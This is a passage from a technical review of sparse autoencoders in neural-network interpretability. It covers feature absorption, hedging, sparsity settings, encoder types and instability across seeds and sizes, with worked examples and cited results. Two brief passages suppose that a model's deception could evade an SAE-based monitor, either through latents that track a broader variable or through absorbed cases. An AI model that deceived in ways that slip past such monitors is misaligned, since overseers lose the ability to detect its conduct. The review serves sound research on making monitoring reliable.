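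Isely, Hillar and Sommer (2010), in *Deciphering subsampled data*, compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 256 numbers to 128. They also used artificial images, each built from eight patterns from a known set. When the patterns were regular waves, the sparse coder identified exactly the right eight in 95.4% of cases, and in all cases once the researchers removed very small coefficients.

A little algebra explains these results. If an image is $x=\Psi a$, where $\Psi$ is a dictionary and only a few entries of $a$ are nonzero, and a layer multiplies the image by a matrix $\Phi$, then

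$$h=\Phi x=(\Phi\Psi)\,a.$$

The dictionary for $h$ is $\Phi\Psi$, which depends on the layer, but the coefficients $a$ are the same as before. Take the two-by-two image (3, 5, 0, 2), which is three times the top row plus two times the right column. Suppose that a layer turns the four pixels $p_1,\dots,p_4$ into three numbers with arbitrary weights:

$$h_1=p_1-p_2+2p_3,\qquad h_2=p_2+p_3-p_4,\qquad h_3=2p_1-p_3+p_4.$$

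The image becomes (−2, 3, 8), the top row becomes (0, 1, 2) and the right column becomes (−1, 0, 1). The image's vector is still three times the top row's plus two times the right column's. A latent with the direction (0, 1, 2) could therefore track the top row of the image, even though no one designed or trained the layer to represent rows.

Interpreters usually name a latent after the inputs that activate it. In this example, the weights determine the latent's direction, but the data determine when it is active, so its name would describe the data. The code's survival is an advantage for Coulter and Isely's groups, who wanted to explain how one brain area could read signals from another through a limited number of nerve fibres, but it is a problem for an interpreter. Language models are much more complicated than a random matrix, though, and their nonlinear layers can destroy sparse structure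 as well as create it.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical structure in a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In the post's simplest example, a model receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. An analysis of the activations would find the curve even though the model doesn't use it. Real data contain far more regularities than a finite model can use, so we should expect activations to contain many such unused patterns.

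Some interpretability researchers have raised this worry about the text used to train an SAE. Suppose a language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE may well learn latents for Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style because they help to compress the activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve directions for them. Having a latent for a concept only because the concept is common in the SAE's training text is a worse problem than missing a concept because that text lacks it, which matters little.

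Such a mistake could matter for safety. Suppose an SAE trained on a model's activations during strategy games has a latent for deception, but the model actually uses a broader variable for power relations, which happens to take similar values whenever one player deceives another. A monitor based on the latent would work in the games but could miss deception elsewhere.

The model may also use a few variables that are active most of the time, while the data contain many things that are each rare. An image network might represent objects by how tree-like and how large they are. A bush is moderately tree-like and small, a fir is very tree-like and large, and a house is large but not tree-like. An SAE could have separate latents for bushes, firs and houses, and so describe each object with one active latent. With a larger dictionary, it could have a separate latent for each species of bush. The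 labels would be accurate, but the network's own variables would measure only tree-likeness and size, and none would stand for firs.

A smaller example in the Apollo post shows why sparsity favours such latents. A model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Suppose "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a red square is their sum. An SAE with separate latents for colour and shape needs two active latents of strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent for "red square" needs a strength of only $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so minimising the penalty favours the combined latent.

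A limited dictionary, however, pushes an SAE towards learning separate factors. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if represented separately but 100 if combined, and an SAE for a language model has to cover thousands of other topics too. The post's reply to comments accepts that SAEs do not always learn combinations, but argues that the sparsest description may not be the one the model uses, so a single layer's activations can't settle which one it uses. This seems right, because if the balance between combinations and separate factors depends on how many latents the researcher allows, the result partly reflects the SAE rather than the model.

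It is even possible that no single dictionary is right. Suppose that some parts of a model look up facts about 1,000 individual animals, with directions $f_i$, while others use 50 attributes such as size and furriness, with directions $g_j$. If the animals are themselves combinations of attributes, the same activation can be written in two ways:

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}c'_j g_j.$$

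Each sum equals $h$, so a dictionary that contained both sets at full strength would reconstruct $2h$. The SAE would have to include only one set or reduce the strengths, and either way some of its latents would not match the variables the model uses.

Finally, some of the variation in a network's activations can be a by-product of its computations. The Apollo post describes a layer that uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$, where later layers use only one weighted sum of the ten. The neurons' activity also varies in other directions, and the direction that matters can be identified only from the next layer's weights, not from the activations.

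### Would training remove the difference?

Defenders of SAEs have a good reply to the worry about data. A language model gets better at predicting text by learning the correlations in it, so training should produce concepts for most of the clusters that an SAE could find. The SAE's limited size may help too. If there are clusters around $y$, $z$ and $y+z$, and the SAE has room for only two, learning $y$ and $z$ works best because their sum describes the third. Such reusable parts are more likely than arbitrary clusters to be the network's own concepts.

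This reply is convincing for common distinctions in text that resembles the model's training data. For example, it would be surprising if a capable language model had learned nothing about legal language. The reply is weaker for text unlike the training data and for rare distinctions, which the model may not have had the capacity to learn or which training may not have rewarded it for learning.

It also answers the Wikipedia example better than the tree example. A network can learn about a cluster without having a separate variable for it. The image network has learned the relevant correlations but stores them in two variables, and the SAE still finds firs.

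Researchers can test the reply by randomizing the network's weights, which should make the latents worse if they come from learned concepts. They can also change the text used to train the SAE. If unfamiliar text leads to spurious latents, text closer to what the model has learned should give better ones.

### Training SAEs on a model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *FaithfulSAE*. They had each language model generate text from only a start-of-text token, collecting around 100 million tokens from most models. They then trained TopK SAEs on the model's activations for this text, and others on its activations for existing datasets. For each dataset, they trained two SAEs with different random seeds and paired their latents one to one. They measured stability as the share of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with their partner's.

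The first comparison used two Pythia models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and three datasets of instructions and answers, which should therefore be unfamiliar to them. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, 29.1% of latents were stable with the model's own text, compared with 22.3%, 22.1% and 12.8% with the instruction datasets. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the figure with the model's own text was 71.5%, almost the same as with two of the instruction datasets (71.4% and 71.3%) and clearly higher than with the third (61.1%).

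Each Pythia model's own text also gave more stable latents than the other model's text did (29.1% against 22.9% for the larger model, and 71.5% against 68.9% for the smaller). Both models were trained on the same data, so this is a hint that the match between text and model itself matters, but the evidence comes from only two models and two seeds per condition.

Ordinary web text mostly gave a larger share of stable latents than the models' own text. The table shows this share for five other models, with The Pile and FineWeb as the existing text.

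| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse and already familiar to these models, whereas the generated text may not cover everything a model can do. This explanation is plausible and fits the view that unfamiliar text is the problem. But the result shows that training on text generated by the model itself does not always prevent instability.

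They also counted "fake features", meaning latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. Using the models' own text gave fewer of these in five of seven models. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, which were themselves trained on The Pile. Fake features were rare in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 68 of 16,384 latents were fake features with the model's own text, compared with about 88 with The Pile and 90 with FineWeb.

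In a third test, Cho and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. The SAEs trained on the models' own text gave the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 cases, often by less than one percentage point.

The choice of text affects what an SAE learns, but these measures can't show which latents are model features. A latent could be stable because the text has a strong regularity that every SAE finds, whether or not the model uses it. A latent that responds to random tokens is probably not very informative, but a latent for Wikipedia's citation format would pass a test for this. Text generated by the model imitates its training data, so it has many of the same regularities.

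### When sparse coding finds the true dictionary

Even if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, an SAE might not find those directions, because other dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out conditions under which no other dictionary can.

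Let $A$ be the true dictionary, with $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, and let each activation be $h_i=Aa_i$, where at most $k$ entries of $a_i$ are nonzero. The first condition is that two different combinations of at most $k$ directions never give the same activation:

$$Aa=Aa'\ \Rightarrow\ a=a'\qquad\text{whenever } a \text{ and } a' \text{ each have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This condition requires any $2k$ of the directions to be linearly independent, which limits both sparsity and overlap. For $k=2$, the dictionary of two rows, two columns and two diagonals fails the condition, because the evenly lit two-by-two image is both the sum of the rows and the sum of the columns. Random directions almost always meet it if $n$ is large enough compared with $k\log(m/k)$.

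The second condition is variety. For every possible set of $k$ directions, there must be $k+1$ samples that combine them with independent random strengths. Hillar and Sommer's theorem states that, with probability one, any other dictionary $B$ with $m$ elements that reproduces all the samples exactly, again using at most $k$ elements each, is the same as $A$ except for the order and scale of its elements:

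$$Aa_i=Bb_i\ \text{for all } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad A=BPD,\qquad b_i=PDa_i.$$

The matrix $P$ reorders the elements and the matrix $D$ rescales them. When $k=1$, each activation lies on one of $m$ lines, and a dictionary that reproduces it with a single element must have an element along that line. With $m$ lines and $m$ elements, each line gets exactly one element, so only the elements' order and scale can vary. When $k=2$, the activations lie on planes, and the plane for directions 1 and 2 meets the plane for directions 1 and 3 along direction 1.

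Variety is the hardest condition to meet with real text. With 10,000 features and only three active at a time, there are about 167 billion possible sets, so the theorem's guarantee takes about 670 billion samples, many more than the 40 billion tokens used to train Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4. That number is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer report that experiments often succeed with less data. But in real text, some combinations hardly ever occur, and some features may always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two such features.

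Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, showing that a good enough approximate reconstruction gives approximately the right dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for when the number of features is unknown, as it usually is in a language model.

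These theorems apply once an algorithm has found a sufficiently sparse and accurate description, but they do not guarantee that training will find one. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs directly, using a simplified version that has no penalty or offsets and shares weights between the encoder and decoder. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first feature has one dimension to itself, and the second and third point in opposite directions along the other dimension. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's best dictionary has all three directions right, but the latents' strengths are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first latent is the most active even though the second feature is the strongest.

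No method could do better in this example, because setting the second feature to 0.2 and the third to 0 would produce the same activation. The example breaks Hillar and Sommer's first condition. Cui and colleagues prove that the simplified SAE recovers everything correctly in the limit where features are so rare that hardly any two are active together. They also assume that features occur independently, which is unrealistic for language.

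Even perfectly recovering the sparse structure in a network's activations would not show where that structure came from. Hillar and Sommer developed their theorem partly to explain why sparse coding still works on images compressed by a random matrix. In that case, the unique code it recovers comes from the original images. When the theorem's conditions hold, sparse coding can find sparse structure that comes from the network's input data as reliably as structure that the network learned.

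### The argument from trained networks

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that training gives networks activations from which sparse coding can recover meaningful features. Klindt and colleagues assume that latent variables $z$ in the world, such as the presence of an elephant, produce the data $x=g(z)$. A network then turns the data into a representation $y=f(x)$. Both functions are nonlinear, but they argue that in a trained network the two together are linear, so $y=\Phi z$ for some matrix $\Phi$.

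The first step relies on a theorem about classifiers. If the data follow a particular cluster model, and a network with a linear classifier on top reaches the lowest possible classification loss, then its representation is a linear function of the latent variables. The second step uses sparse coding. If at most $K$ of $N$ latent variables are active at a time, and the representation has $M$ dimensions, then the latent variables can be recovered with high probability when $M$ exceeds some constant times $K\log(N/K)$. With a constant of 1 and a million latent variables, 100 active ones would need about 920 dimensions and 400 would need about 3,130. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors, with 2,304 entries, would be long enough for the first case but not the second. The true constant could change this considerably.

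As evidence for the first step, Klindt and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, whereas adding the pictures' pixels gave no significant improvement. This suggests that the network creates linear structure that the images lack, which partly answers the worry about inherited structure. However, an untrained network of the same architecture would be a better control than raw pixels, because it would show whether training is responsible.

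If the argument works, it is a more rigorous version of the reply that training produces concepts for the clusters in the data. But several of its assumptions are unverified for language models, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps themselves:

- The theorem applies to classifiers at the global optimum. Predicting the next token is a form of classification, but no one has shown that real language models come close enough to the optimum. The theorem also covers only the representation that feeds the final classifier, while researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.
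- The theorem assumes as many dimensions as latent variables, so it does not cover superposition, which is the reason for using sparse coding in the first place. Its latent variables are also dense and lie on a sphere, whereas the second step needs sparse ones.
- Some variables, such as the orientation of an object, are circular or curved and do not fit a single straight direction.
- A plain sum can't represent which properties belong together. A blue triangle with a red square would give the same vector as a blue square with a red triangle.

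The second step also has a practical weakness, because its guarantees apply to sparse coding with a full search for the coefficients, while an SAE's encoder computes them in a single pass. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder cannot achieve optimal recovery, and they suggest this may be one reason SAEs do not always find the same features.

There is a further gap between representing a variable and using it. The first step identifies the latent variables only up to a linear transformation. For any invertible matrix $R$,

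$$y=\Phi z=(\Phi R^{-1})(Rz),$$

so the same activations are also a linear function of the mixed variables $Rz$. Training explains why the representation is linear, but the assumption that $z$ is sparse is what singles out $z$ from all the possible mixtures. Later layers could still compute with some of the mixtures. To find out, researchers need information about those layers, such as their weights or how the output responds to small changes in the activations, and a standard SAE uses neither.

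## How the penalty, encoder, dictionary size and seed shape the output

After choosing a network, a layer and a body of text, a researcher still has to choose a sparsity rule, an encoder, a number of latents and a random seed. Each choice can change which latents the SAE learns from the same activations.

### A penalty that prefers the wrong dictionary

Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, as perpendicular directions of length one. B occurs only together with A, as "dog" occurs only together with "animal". An SAE with two latents therefore sees two kinds of activation, A and A + B. It can reconstruct both perfectly with the true directions, A and B. It can also do so with A and the normalized sum

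$$C=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Activation | L1 cost with A and B | L1 cost with A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty favours the wrong dictionary, as it did with the red square. Limiting the dictionary size could help in the red square case, but it makes no difference here because both dictionaries have two latents. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it also favours the wrong dictionary, because that dictionary represents A + B with one active latent instead of two.

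A one-pass encoder can produce this solution exactly. If the first latent's template is A − B, its match is 1 for A and 0 for A + B. If the second latent's template is √2 B, its match is 0 for A and √2 for A + B. The first latent is then active for every animal except dogs. An interpreter who looked only at its strongest examples would label it "animal" and miss the exception.

The wrong dictionary works because B never occurs alone. To rebuild B alone from A and C, the SAE would need a negative amount of A, which ReLU rules out. The problem remains when A and B have unequal strengths. If A has strength $a$ and B has a strength $b$ no greater than $a$, the penalty is $a+b$ with the true dictionary and about $a+0.41b$ with the wrong one.

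Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect feature absorption. They trained a small SAE on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only when another did, the SAE learned the same two latents for that pair as in the worked case, and still recovered the other two features.

The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching it off affected the model's spelling of "short" far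 more than switching off any other latent did, but this no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component.

This is better evidence than the toy example because it shows that the model uses the information the "starts with S" latent misses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They measured it only for first letters and only up to layer 17, so its extent for other concepts is uncertain. But a latent for deceptive behaviour could similarly fail to activate in some cases, and a monitor that relied on it would miss them.

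### Composed features in toy data

The penalty can also combine features when neither implies the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Till's work on how an SAE may create a latent for "red triangle" in addition to latents for "red" and "triangle".

The smallest toy datasets are especially likely to produce such latents. If every activation combines one of two colours with one of two shapes, all at strength 1, an SAE needs four latents whether it represents the individual colours and shapes or their combinations. Limiting the dictionary size therefore doesn't favour the individual colours and shapes, and the penalty determines which the SAE learns.

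It's also debatable whether the SAE makes a mistake in the two-by-two case. The data are four points, and nothing about them makes colour and shape more real than the four combinations. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, single combined latents could no longer reconstruct the data, and separate latents for colour and shape would have an advantage. Toy data like these can show which solution the penalty favours, but they can't settle whether the SAE is wrong, because there are no later layers to show how the activation is used.

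### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but narrow SAEs have another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. A latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

Take A and B again, but give the SAE only one latent. Suppose A occurs alone in 30% of activations, A + B occurs in 10%, and the rest are zero. If the latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with A, turned towards B, the average squared error is

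$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that points exactly along A has an error of 0.10. The lowest error, about 0.07, occurs 17 degrees away from A, where the latent contains about 0.3 units of B for each unit of A. A principal component analysis around zero would return this same direction. Small networks trained on incompletely whitened photographs also learned patterns that resembled principal components.

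Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for the same probabilities and found that an L1 penalty did not move the minimum. When they made two features less likely to occur together than apart, the latent gained a negative component of the missing feature. With enough latents for both features, the SAE recovered them despite the correlation.

One test of hedging in Gemma-2-2B added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent had partly represented what a new latent learns, it should lose that part once the new latent exists. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still detectable at 65,536. In one case, a single added latent learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style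 sheets.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity rule | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different | Similar |
| Worse in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together, so that its first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own. This discourages absorption, because a gap in a general latent would worsen the smallest dictionary's reconstruction. But the smaller dictionaries' narrowness causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues weighted the levels so that the two errors partly cancel, which gave nearly correct latents in a toy model. The weighting improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B, but they don't expect one set of weights to suit every latent.

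### Too few active latents

Researchers often treat L0, the average number of active latents, as a free choice between a sparser description (lower L0) and a better reconstruction (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, which is the number of features that are actually active. If L0 is lower than that, the SAE learns wrong directions even when it has a latent for every feature.

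Suppose an SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. A occurs alone in 20% of activations, B occurs alone in another 20%, and the two occur together in 10%. With the true directions, each A + B leaves an error of 1, so the average is 0.1. If each latent tilts towards the other by an angle $\theta$, the average becomes

$$0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)+0.4\sin^2\theta.$$

For a small tilt, the first term falls in proportion to $\theta$ and the second rises only in proportion to $\theta^2$. A slight tilt therefore lowers the error, which reaches its minimum of about 0.076 at 13 degrees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

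They confirmed this with five features, an average of two active at a time. They started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of its latents picked up a component of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four. When they made that correlation negative, the component became negative too. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

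A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, whereas one with the correct dictionary had 4.88. Anyone following the usual practice of comparing SAEs by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some extent, while at 18 many were still right. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training led to the correct features, but starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong.

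Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, because latents that mix the same features resemble one another. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents also identified labelled concepts best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so this mixing would be widespread.

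The figure of 200 is not a general rule, though. In the absorption study, first-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 100, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

### What an encoder can pick out

Encoders also differ in which groups of activations a single latent can respond to. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an encoder's last step as a projection, which replaces the list of matches $v$ with the closest list in an allowed set $S$:

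$$g(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\|\pi-v\|^2.$$

ReLU projects onto the set of lists without negative numbers, so (2, −1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0, 0.5). TopK with $k=1$ projects onto the lists in that set with at most one nonzero number, so the same list becomes (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU, which sets a match to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, combines ReLU with a second projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

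With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three clusters of activations lie in the same direction at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, no such latent can respond to the middle cluster alone, because any side of a flat boundary that contains it also contains one of the others. TopK latents compete to be active, which gives their regions more flexible shapes and suits concepts that point in different directions. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which is appropriate only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

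Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, when a straight line could separate a cluster from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1, meaning they were active for every point in the cluster and for nothing else. Otherwise, their F1 score stayed below about 0.5. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

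They also designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. It identified both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE's best latents matched four of ten image classes perfectly, including French horns and tench, a type of fish.

SpaDE's success is not very surprising, because the test data consist of clusters separated by distance, as SpaDE assumes. The concepts are also mutually exclusive, whereas superposition involves several features at once. The other encoders' failures are more informative, because they follow from the shapes of the regions and appear where the theory predicts.

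On whitened photographs, k-means and sparse coding learned nearly the same filters, even though k-means encodes inputs by their distance to learned points. Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of method matters more for network activations than for photographs.

### One pass or a full search

An SAE's encoder also loses some accuracy because it computes all coefficients in a single pass. Elhage and colleagues' toy network arranged five features as a pentagon, so neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. If only feature 2 is active, with a strength of 4, it registers as 1.24 on the template for its neighbour, feature 1. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, it registers as 1 on that template. A threshold high enough to ignore the 1.24 caused by feature 2 would also miss feature 1 at a strength of 1.

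Changing the template doesn't help, because every direction that avoids both neighbours of feature 1 also points away from feature 1. A full search for the sparsest description doesn't have this problem, because four units of feature 2 explain the first activation exactly.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can be active at once, and few enough are active that a full search could still recover them. Then an encoder made of a linear step and a fixed nonlinearity cannot recover every such code. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. Their experiments did not include TopK, whose latents compete and which would get the pentagon example right with $k=1$.

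One study compared methods on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at a time. Sparse coding with a full search recovered the coefficients more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), measured by correlation with the true values, and the dictionary about 10% better. The difference between encoders was larger in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

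The advantage of a full search was less clear on activations from GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe 500 latents from each method and predict where each latent would be active. The predictions had a median F1 score of around 0.6 for both the SAE and the full search, and 0.83 for an encoder with an extra hidden layer. The full search may have done poorly because the researchers had not optimized it for this scale. It also reconstructed the activations less accurately than the other two methods.

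The extra layer's high score is also hard to interpret. Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a more powerful one might extract features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this preference too restrictive because so much computation comes before each layer. They may be right, but a clear description of a latent can't show whether the network or the encoder computed the distinction that the latent represents.

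### Recovering known features

Absorption and hedging both depend on features occurring together in particular ways. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the 3,200 features were independent, and each SAE had the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones. Even so, when all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs failed, and only TopK succeeded.

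In a harder and more realistic version, the rarest features occurred in about three of every million activations and the most common in about 6%. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, and almost all of those were among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing more than 90% of the features that produced them.

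The test is demanding. As a rule of thumb, recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ takes about $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions, which comes to 101 for this test, and it has 100. But TopK succeeded in the easier version, so the features were recoverable there.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has more room. It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and the same rule requires only about 210 dimensions. The features are correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

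The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, recovered the features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the errors come from the SAEs, since the features in this benchmark are linear directions. That is convincing for the benchmark, but real activations could add other problems.

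They also tested a Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It explained more variance than any other SAE but matched the true features poorly. When they reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, it explained even more variance and matched the features even worse. It apparently used accidental overlaps to lower the reconstruction error.

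This seems to contradict O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a more thorough search helps. One difference is that their dictionaries had room for every feature, while those in *SynthSAEBench* had room for only a quarter of them. If no available dictionary is correct, a more flexible encoder may just find better ways to use wrong latents.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark. The table shows the average similarity between the true features and the closest latents, where 1 is a perfect match.

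| SAE | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four SAEs did better with 100 active latents than with 20, although the true average is 34. This supports the view that an L0 that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. But the Matryoshka SAE came last here, after doing best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two groups used different measures and training settings, so neither ranking reliably shows which SAE is best. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where Korznikov and colleagues found it no more convincing than the others.

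### Different seeds

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, but they can check whether retraining an SAE produces the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired latents as Cho and colleagues did, with the same threshold of 0.7, but counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE.

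Two training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs of an SAE with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run.

The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2, but with L1 penalties and fewer latents.

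Unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity with a score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents.

### Different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger SAE only adds detail. If so, researchers could use the largest one they could train and treat its latents as the basic units. The team moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace latents that already behaved similarly.

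They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Many of the first SAE's latents were combinations of directions similar to latents in a smaller SAE. In an example from related work, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Small SAEs are thus incomplete, and the latents of large SAEs are often not basic units.

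A meta-SAE might undo some absorption, since C in the worked case is the sum of A and B. But it's also an SAE, with its own size and sparsity rule, so the parts it finds are no more certain to be the network's own variables than the original latents were. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for other methods or choosing a size that suits the task. The second option is reasonable for someone who wants a useful description, but it means giving up on a complete list of the model's features.

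### What disagreement between runs implies

Low agreement between two SAEs means that neither one's latents can be treated as the complete list of features, but the latents they don't share may still be real. Suppose a model has 16,384 equally common features, and two SAEs each recover 4,096 of them at random. The SAEs would share only about 25% of their latents, even though every latent matches a real feature.

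But this simple account can't explain all of Paulo and Belrose's results. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs. The measured figure was 35%, so some latents reappear often and others almost never. Those that rarely reappear could come from a very large set of uncommon features, or they could be accidents of one run. We can't tell which by counting matches.

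Two SAEs can also represent the same structure with different directions. Suppose a feature occupies a plane, and each SAE covers it with three latents 120 degrees apart. If one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other, the closest latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 and don't count as shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

The shared latents don't depend on the starting weights, which is real evidence in their favor, but they can still be wrong. With A and B, the penalty pushes every run towards the same wrong dictionary, so the runs could agree completely. So the greater stability of L1 SAEs doesn't show that their latents are more accurate.

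Agreement between runs would be stronger evidence of a real feature if the runs also differed in penalty, encoder and dictionary size, because a latent that kept reappearing would be less likely to come from any one of those choices. It could still come from a regularity in the text that the network never learned to use. To test for that, researchers have to change the network as well.

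## Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any pattern an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. Researchers have trained SAEs on such networks since 2023, and in the early experiments the latents looked much worse than those from trained networks. But a larger study in 2025 found that scores on the usual measures of SAE quality often barely differ between random and trained networks.

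### Early experiments

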